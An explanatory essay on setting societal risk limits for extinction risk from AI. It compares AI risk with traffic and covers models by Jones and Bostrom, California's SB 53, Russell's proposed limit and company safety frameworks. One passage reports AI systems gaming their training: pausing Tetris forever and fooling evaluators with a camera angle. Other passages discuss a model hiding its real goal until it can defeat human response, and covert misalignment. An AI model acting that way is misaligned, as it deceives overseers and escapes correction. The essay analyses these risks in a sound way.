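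A British committee chose a slope of −1 for the transport of dangerous substances, and Dutch officials chose −2 for filling stations that sold LPG. If two limits with these slopes agree at 10 deaths, the Dutch one is 100 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. People can debate that difference with real accidents in mind. Neither group was considering human extinction, so their choices don't show how rare it should be.

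| Rule | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 8,300 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 |
| British point, slope −1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Kent's reading of radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| The same, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁶, and none of the rows is a standard for extinction-level risk. The numbers in the lower rows are impossible to check. Reviewers could not confirm even the far larger accident probabilities in the *Reactor Safety Study*. If a calculation gives a number as small as those in the lower rows, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is much greater than the number itself.

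American agencies often use a cut-off of 1 in a million for individual risk, usually over a lifetime. Adler argued in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that fully rational decision makers would have no moral reason to treat a low probability as such a threshold. Real officials cannot analyse everything, so a cut-off might still be justified because it saves effort. That defence is weak when a risk just below the cut-off could mean thousands of expected deaths a year.

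### Parfit's three outcomes

All these rules except the one that counts future lives treat extinction as 8.3 billion deaths and nothing more. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit questioned this by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Today the first difference would be 8.2 billion deaths and the second 83 million. Parfit expected most people to say that the first was greater, but he thought that the second was. In a talk, *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) explained that Parfit cared most about the future that extinction would take away. After a war that killed 99% of humanity, the survivors could rebuild.

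Scale aversion cannot represent Parfit's ranking. α would have to be about 69 for the weight n^α to make the last 1% of deaths count for more than the first 99%. The ranking needs a separate value for humanity's survival, which an F–N curve does not include.

The view also assumes that the survivors are more likely than not to rebuild. If the 1% had only a 30% chance of rebuilding, the first war would already have destroyed 70% of the expected future, and the first step would be greater than the second even on Parfit's terms.

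Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They asked people to rank the outcomes, then asked those who ranked them as Parfit expected which step was greater. The table shows the share who chose the second step, from 80% to 100%.

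| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

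Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The results for the zebra and sterility versions fit this explanation, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. They also suggested that more reflection might bring people closer to Parfit's view, but half of the British participants still chose the first step after the reminder. The last version stipulates both recovery and a future without war or sadness, which leaves neither in doubt. Among people who regarded reducing such risks as the most important cause, 24 of 28 chose the second step without these stipulations.

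*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports how the public ranks extinction among other problems. About two-thirds of Americans called extinction within the next 100 years bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. On average, Americans ranked preventing it above reducing car crashes but below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to be the top priority. Taken literally, a 5% chance per century means about 4 million expected deaths a year. Briefly teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities, so they probably do not set them that way.

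On another view, only the deaths of existing people count. People who are never born lose nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss, so the last 1% of deaths are as bad as any other 1%. The hardest case for this view is universal sterility, which kills nobody. Defenders of the view can say only that sterility would harm the living, who would grow old without children or anyone to care for them. Kent thought the living would lose something more, because human lives have value largely as part of a continuing history, but conceded that this idea raises difficulties.

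Someone who counts only existing people can still accept Kent's objection to the collider bounds, because the 120 expected deaths include only people alive at the time. Only the further factor of ten million depends on counting future generations.

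## Why an AI extinction risk cannot be compared like a traffic risk

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Among 8.3 billion people, that is an average individual risk of about 1 in 7,000 a year. Suppose advanced AI had a 1 in 7,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person would run the same risk from AI as from traffic, and expected deaths would be the same, at about 1.2 million a year.

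Over a century at these rates, traffic would kill about 116 million people, but humanity would survive. AI would have a 1.4% chance of killing everyone and a 98.6% chance of killing no one. The yearly death toll from AI would have a standard deviation of 98 million, compared with about 1,100 for traffic if road deaths were independent of one another.

Published estimates of AI risk usually cover a longer period than a year. If the yearly probability p is constant, the chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 10% chance in ten years therefore corresponds to

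p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1% a year. That is 75 times the average risk on the roads. It amounts to 87 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 62 million people who now die each year from all causes. A comparison with traffic can seem reassuring only at much lower estimates. The two risks are equal when the chance of extinction in ten years is 0.14%.

Traffic kills at much the same rate every year, but the danger from AI might be concentrated in the few years when companies first build systems that people cannot control. In that case, an analyst who compared the risks one year at a time could correctly rank AI below traffic until shortly before a catastrophe.

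### Planes, drugs and reactors

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* remarked that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It likened the situation to an imagined announcement by Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the odds with an American football team's chance of reaching the playoffs.

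The football comparison shows how likely 10% is, but not what people would lose. The plane is a better match for individual risk, though a crash leaves everyone on the ground unharmed and a nervous passenger can refuse to board. The reactor is far safer. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated its yearly chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than 1%. The remark about drugs is too sweeping, because patients with a fatal illness sometimes accept treatments that might kill them.

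All these comparisons make the risk from AI look large, and none of them suggests that people who accept cars should accept AI. But that argument is easy to make with a lower estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% in ten years could say that AI is less dangerous than road traffic, and the arithmetic would be correct.

### The argument in four premises

The case against that reasoning has four premises.

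1. Two hazards with the same individual risk can have very different distributions of deaths.
2. After extinction, nobody can recover, compensate the victims or learn from the mistake.
3. Analysts count traffic deaths from records, but an AI extinction risk is a judgement on which experts differ widely.
4. People tolerate traffic because it benefits them, because they have some control over their own risk, and because governments can adjust the rules. AI developers would impose an extinction risk on everyone.

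People's tolerance of traffic risk therefore cannot show that an AI extinction risk is acceptable, even if the risk to each individual is the same.

The figures for a century of traffic and a century of AI prove the premise that the two risks distribute deaths differently, but, as with the heaters and the depot, they do not prove that the difference matters. Schelling's family would rather share one aircraft than risk bereavement. Their preference even suggests a reason to prefer extinction, because nobody would be left to mourn.

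Some losses occur only if everyone dies, such as the end of every language and institution and, for Parfit, of the whole human future. A person can care about these losses without giving extra weight to large accidents in general. British travellers saw little difference between one train crash and many separate deaths, but they were thinking of crashes after which the country carries on. A comparison of individual risks therefore leaves out something that many people care about, although this does not prove that extinction is worse than the same expected number of road deaths.

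### Mistakes that nobody survives

The global rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, although the number of motor vehicles grew by more than a billion. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. WHO recommends a "safe system", which assumes that people will make mistakes and tries to keep crash forces survivable. Governments can see from each year's records which measures work.

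If a government underestimates the danger of its roads by a factor of ten, the error will show in the records within a year, but an error of the same size about extinction would stay hidden. If analysts believe the yearly risk is 1 in 7,000 when it is really 1 in 700, the chance of ten years without extinction is 98.6% instead of 99.9%, so ten such years would barely help anyone tell which estimate is right. The prospect of paying damages also could not deter a developer from causing extinction, since no court or claimant would be left.

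People can, however, learn from failures that fall short of extinction. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes several. One AI system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another used the camera angle to make human evaluators believe a robot hand was completing its task. A third, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. These failures did little harm because developers could switch the systems off or change the training.

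Lessons from harmless failures help only if a dangerous failure resembles them. Shulman and Thornley worry about a system that performs well in training and conceals its real goal until AI systems are strong enough to defeat any human response. A good safety record would then be poor evidence of safety. The weight given to the finality of extinction should therefore depend on how much warning people can expect, which is disputed.

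### Counted deaths and judged probabilities

In May 2026, WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) still gave an earlier figure of about 1.19 million road deaths a year, less than 3% above the July figure. Estimates of the risk from AI vary far more, and many describe different events.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% |
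| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | none stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | none stated | 25% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 10% |
| Median researcher in a 2022 survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | none stated | 5% |
| A comment on an online essay | Human extinction | 10 years | 1 in 10 million |

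Axios reported the first three estimates, and Shulman and Thornley reported the next two. The last is from a reader of *AI might kill everyone*, which itself puts the chance of doom at a few percent. Only the estimates with a stated period can be converted to a yearly risk, and the event in Ord's estimate could leave many people alive. The two ten-year estimates differ by a factor of at least a million. The reader started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in ten years, and then guessed a chance a hundred times lower. But no other mammal has built AI, so the lifespans of other species are weak evidence about the risk from AI.

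Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. This looks like a small event tree, but both numbers are judgements, whereas Rasmussen's team had failure records for many pumps and valves. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Axios noted that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

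Uncertainty of this kind does not make the risk small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1.4% chance that the risk is 10% in ten years and a 98.6% chance that it is zero. The average is 0.14%, the same as for traffic. To be confident that AI is safer than the roads, a person must therefore be almost 99% sure that Hubinger is wrong. The calculation's weakness is that whoever names the highest number has a great deal of influence on the result. A sceptic can reasonably disregard such guesses, but then has no number to compare with the traffic figure.

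Some judgement about the risk of extinction from AI is possible without records, just as regulators have to make decisions about reactor accidents and floods that nobody has seen. But listing a guess about that risk beside a count of traffic deaths does not make the guess as reliable as the count.

### Why people put up with traffic

The contrast between chosen and imposed risks is not clear-cut, because traffic risk is also partly imposed. More than half of the people killed on the roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A child who has to cross a busy street did not choose the traffic. Low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of road deaths.

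It is also doubtful that present traffic risks are acceptable. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, called all road deaths preventable and none of them acceptable, and governments aim to halve them between 2021 and 2030. People tolerate the current toll while trying to reduce it. This makes the fourth premise less clear-cut, but it doesn't support using traffic as a standard. If today's road risk is too high, showing that an AI risk is equal to it doesn't show that the AI risk is acceptable.

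People have more control over their risk in traffic than over their risk from AI extinction. A motorcyclist who wears a good helmet reduces the risk of death in a crash more than sixfold, and some drivers can take the train. Nobody can reduce their own share of an extinction risk by declining to use AI. Vrijling's limit for Dutch hazards is 10,000 times higher for a voluntary activity than for an imposed one without benefits. AI has benefits, and they may prove far greater than those of cars, but its defenders have to establish them because the usefulness of cars cannot justify a danger from AI.

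The argument succeeds, but it does not show that the risk from AI is large or that every extinction risk is unacceptable. Someone could still defend the risk by weighing AI's benefits against its dangers. A high individual risk can also count against a hazard, even though a low one does not show that the hazard is acceptable. For example, a 1% annual risk of death is about 100 times HSE's upper limit for members of the public, regardless of how one judges many people dying at once.

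### Prevention without any appeal to extinction

Some advocates of more spending on AI safety think individual risk is enough to justify it. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people.

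1. From Ord they took risks over the next 100 years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%.
2. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. Since at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, each American has about a 1% chance of being killed this way in the next decade. This is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
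3. A package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The package passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and with less cautious assumptions its benefits are more than 20 times its cost. The weakest step is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, but they do not derive the figure from evidence about each measure. AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is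 for biological threats, so little can be inferred from the total about what spending on AI would achieve.

Jones's calculation concerns AI alone. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. How much to spend on AI also depends on how far money can reduce the danger. In Jones's model, spending a share x of GDP every year changes the risk of extinction to

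δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and a measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, realised after ten years. Half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, which makes a equal to 6.93. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to

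0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93 × 0.158) = 0.67%

This calculation counts only the interests of people alive now. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

In Jones's model, if the other baseline values stay the same, the best spending on reducing AI extinction risk falls to zero once the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. An extinction risk equal to that of traffic, 0.14%, is under that threshold. In a variant where the decision maker also values a future generation as large as the present population, the same formula would justify spending nearly 9% of GDP to reduce a 0.14% risk. Individual risk alone can justify large precautions if the ten-year risk is around 1%, but at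 the traffic level of 0.14%, the decision depends on whether extinction counts for more than the deaths of living people.

### AI as risky surgery

A harder objection is that AI might save more lives than it endangers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2024, imagined a planner who decides once whether to use a powerful AI. With probability δ everyone dies at once. Otherwise consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare when AI succeeds, the planner should use it as long as δ is below

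δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

In some versions AI also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer.

| γ | Highest tolerable risk with faster growth | With faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, greater wealth alone justifies only a small extinction risk, because rich people gain little from more wealth. Even an immediate rise to infinite consumption would increase the tolerable risk to only 7.1% if γ is 2. Longer lives increase the tolerable risk much more because they are measured in the same units as the lives at stake.

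Jones acknowledged that the model treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones added that many people feel the two are different, and that allowing for this could lower the tolerable risk. The model's planner also cannot wait while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for a pause and for economic growth without advanced AI, and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

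The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the common analogy between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people already die every day. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then lengthen the average life if

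(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

These thresholds apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best course is often to wait some months or a few years while safety improves, and rarely much longer. Researchers could learn fastest once the finished system existed, so in many versions of the model it is best to build it quickly and then pause before full use.

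The surgery analogy omits the difference between people dying separately and everyone dying together. If 8.3 billion patients each had a separate operation with a 10% risk of death, about 830 million would die and 7.5 billion would live for centuries. A single operation on everyone, with the same risk, would have a 10% chance of killing them all. Life expectancy is 1,260 years in both cases, so Bostrom's inequality gives the same result for both.

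Patients can also decide for themselves which risks to accept, whereas a single AI launch exposes everyone to the same risk. If success adds 20 years of life, a person with 10 years left gains years on average when the risk of death is below 67%, but a person with 60 years left gains only when it is below 25%. Bostrom recognises this conflict, noting that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

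In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered only the interests of existing people. He wrote that existential risk becomes a central concern once possible future generations also count, and that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would still quote it to argue for speeding up AI development. Bostrom replied that considering only existing people was a component of a more plausible view, not the view to endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

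Anyone who objects to all extinction risk has to answer Jones and Bostrom, because refusing to build AI would also let people die whom AI might have saved. Both weigh the possible benefits of AI against its dangers, which the comparison with traffic does not do, and neither relies on the fact that people accept cars.

### Whether the probability means anything

Other critics doubt that AI could kill everyone, or that estimating the probability is useful. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a study by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

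Researchers concluded in 2025 that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people. But the researchers thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, and they counted pandemics as a plausible extinction threat.

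Vermeer's case is a good reason to consider extinction less likely than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The survivors matter enormously on Parfit's view, but they hardly affect individual risk. In a pandemic that kills 99.99% of people, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, so the expected deaths are almost the same as in extinction. Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI in lasting control of the world would not need to hurry and could kill the survivors later. The reply assumes that an AI could gain such control and would want to use it this way, which the RAND team had not set out to test.

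In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) objects that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Benthall defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. If an engineered virus kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI has only made it cheaper or quicker to produce. Benthall therefore argues that people who fear this outcome should demand better public health institutions and rules against making such viruses by any method.

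That is sensible advice, but an indirect cause can still add to a risk. A wind turbine, for example, adds to the risk from a chemical site if a broken blade could hit the site. If the yearly chance of a virus that ends humanity were 1 in 10,000 without AI and 1 in 1,000 with it, AI would add 9 in 10,000 to the risk, but nobody knows either number. Benthall also recognises a different fear, that AI systems themselves might come to dominate humanity. Benthall wants social scientists to study how well people could resist, for example by cutting off the energy and components the systems need.

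If Vermeer and Benthall are right to distrust the probabilities, their doubts apply to low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who thinks the hazard is undefined cannot also claim that it is smaller than the traffic risk.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this question in October 2026, after joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculated that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, or about seven years of road deaths. The calculation requires an estimate of the reduction but not of the total risk, and nobody can measure either. Gowers had long worried more about climate change and was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position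 on AI, but thought that with such high stakes, this uncertainty was a reason for more people to study the danger.

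## Attempts to set societal risk limits for AI

A limit on societal risk needs a number of deaths and a frequency. Britain's criterion for major industrial sites is 50 deaths at most once in 5,000 years. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also uses the number 50 but has no frequency.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the events listed in the law, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The main indication of how likely the harm must be is the word "material", which could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million.

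New York's legislature originally set the figure at 100 deaths or serious injuries in its RAISE Act. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies set their own risk limits. They must define how much risk they accept and allow a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms a company's risk estimate may take: a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

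| Rule | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| British criterion for industrial sites | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Material", with no number |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California |
| EU code of practice | Each company decides | Each company decides, in words or numbers |

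The American definitions also differ from the British criterion in that they determine which risks a developer must assess, not which are intolerable. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage such risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of being fined by committing to less in its framework.

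California's definition treats 51 deaths and 8.3 billion deaths alike, so adding a frequency would not make it an adequate risk limit. At Britain's frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, an incident that kills 51 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year, while extinction amounts to 1.66 million. The definition also excludes harm that kills people one at a time, however many die.

### Russell's limit for extinction

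Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed limiting the risk of extinction from AI to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Russell starts from a limit on nuclear meltdowns of 1 in 10 million a year and reasons that the limit for extinction should be lower because extinction would be far worse.

Russell's starting figure of 1 in 10 million a year is much stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that American regulators use as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core. It is closer to what designers calculate for some of the newest models. The actual rate has been higher than both. Five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. If Russell had started from the American benchmark and tightened it by the same factors, the limit for extinction would be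 between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, which allows 8,300 to 83,000 expected deaths a year.

A meltdown limit also applies to each reactor. With about 440 reactors worldwide, a limit of 1 in 10 million would allow an average of about one meltdown every 23,000 years. A limit on extinction has to cover all AI developers together, because humanity can become extinct only once. If ten companies each had a risk of 1 in 100 million, the total would be 1 in 10 million, the figure Russell started from.

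Russell's proposed limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a nuclear meltdown, which is surprisingly lenient if judged by deaths alone. The worst accident in the *Reactor Safety Study* would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, and extinction would kill 2.5 million times as many. If every death counted equally, a limit of 1 in 10 million for that accident would imply a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for extinction. Russell's proposal corresponds to an α between 0.16 and 0.31.

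That does not make it a bad proposal, since nobody could check compliance with a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Russell's range also happens to match Kent's estimate of the natural risk of extinction from asteroids, so it can be defended as a version of the asteroid test. Kent's objection to that test would then apply to it too.

Even Russell's figures are far too low to confirm from experience. Showing from the record alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million, with 95% confidence, would take 300 million years without an extinction. A developer would have to argue from the system's design, as reactor engineers do, but without the engineers' records of how often each part fails. At present the limit would mainly put the burden of proof on developers, since even someone who thinks the risk negligible could not show that it meets the limit. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% in ten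 years would consider the risk one million to ten million times too high.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

AI companies mostly avoid this difficulty by setting capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which state a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release.

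*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back below.

Suppose a regulator decides that one model may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose also that analysts estimate that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model that doubles their chances would add 10 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. The capability threshold would then be at or below the level of help that doubles a group's chances, and a model that reached that level would need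 safeguards that block 99% of the added risk. If 100 groups a year made attempts, the same safeguards would leave the added risk at ten times the limit.

Because such estimates are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The Dutch orientation value for group risk also guided decisions without determining them, but a court could examine a Dutch authority's reasons for exceeding it, whereas an AI company would often judge its own product.

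Limits from other industries are of little help in choosing a limit for AI. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Basing the limit on revenue, as proposed for passenger ferries, would work badly for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

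The number also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company sets a limit for each kind of attack but none for the total, it can meet every limit while the total risk grows with each new kind of attack. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks mostly judge risks one by one and rarely explain how to combine them.

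### What companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from AI would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One group of criteria covered whether a company had stated the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity.

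All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could measure. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk.

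The scores are based on what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents indicate. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, was the lead author of the risk-management proposal behind the criteria, so a low score partly means that a company did not follow SaferAI's advice. The finding that a company stated no risk tolerance is less open to this objection because anyone can check its documents for the number.

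Some companies measure a new model's risk against a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several in use, including a company's previous model and its competitors' models, and warn that total risk can rise unnoticed while each increase looks small. If each release is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk from earlier models, 50 releases could add 0.5% a year, which is 25 times the frequency Britain allows for an accident with 50 deaths at one site.

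A company can also change its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A limit that the company can revise gives outsiders little protection, even though the company may well need to revise a rule written before anyone understood the technology.

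### A risk rated "low"

Anthropic publishes more about its risk estimates than most developers, and outside experts have reviewed several of them. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automating AI research "very low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this rating in May 2026 and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far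 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their review for METR was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic supplied extensive further data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

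Two readers can agree that a risk is "low" and still disagree about its frequency. Anthropic's argument includes the claims that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that a catastrophe from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if all three claims prove wrong. Two readers could still translate these words into different chances of a catastrophe over a year.

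| What goes wrong | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| The model has strong covert capabilities | 20% | 5% |
| It is severely misaligned and nobody knows | 5% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 |

Both readers could accept every sentence of the argument, yet the second reader's result equals the British frequency for 50 deaths and the first reader's is 20 times higher. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the failures are independent. A model with strong covert capabilities would probably be better at hiding its misalignment and at defeating safeguards, so both results may be too low.

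### Modelling frequency and size separately

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrowed a model from insurance that keeps the two halves of societal risk apart. One part gives the number of catastrophic events in a period, and the other gives the loss from each:

Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_K

Here K is the number of events, which happen independently at an average rate λ (lambda), and each Z is the loss from one event. If the losses are deaths, the model gives an F–N curve directly, because F(N) is λ times the probability that an event kills at least N people.

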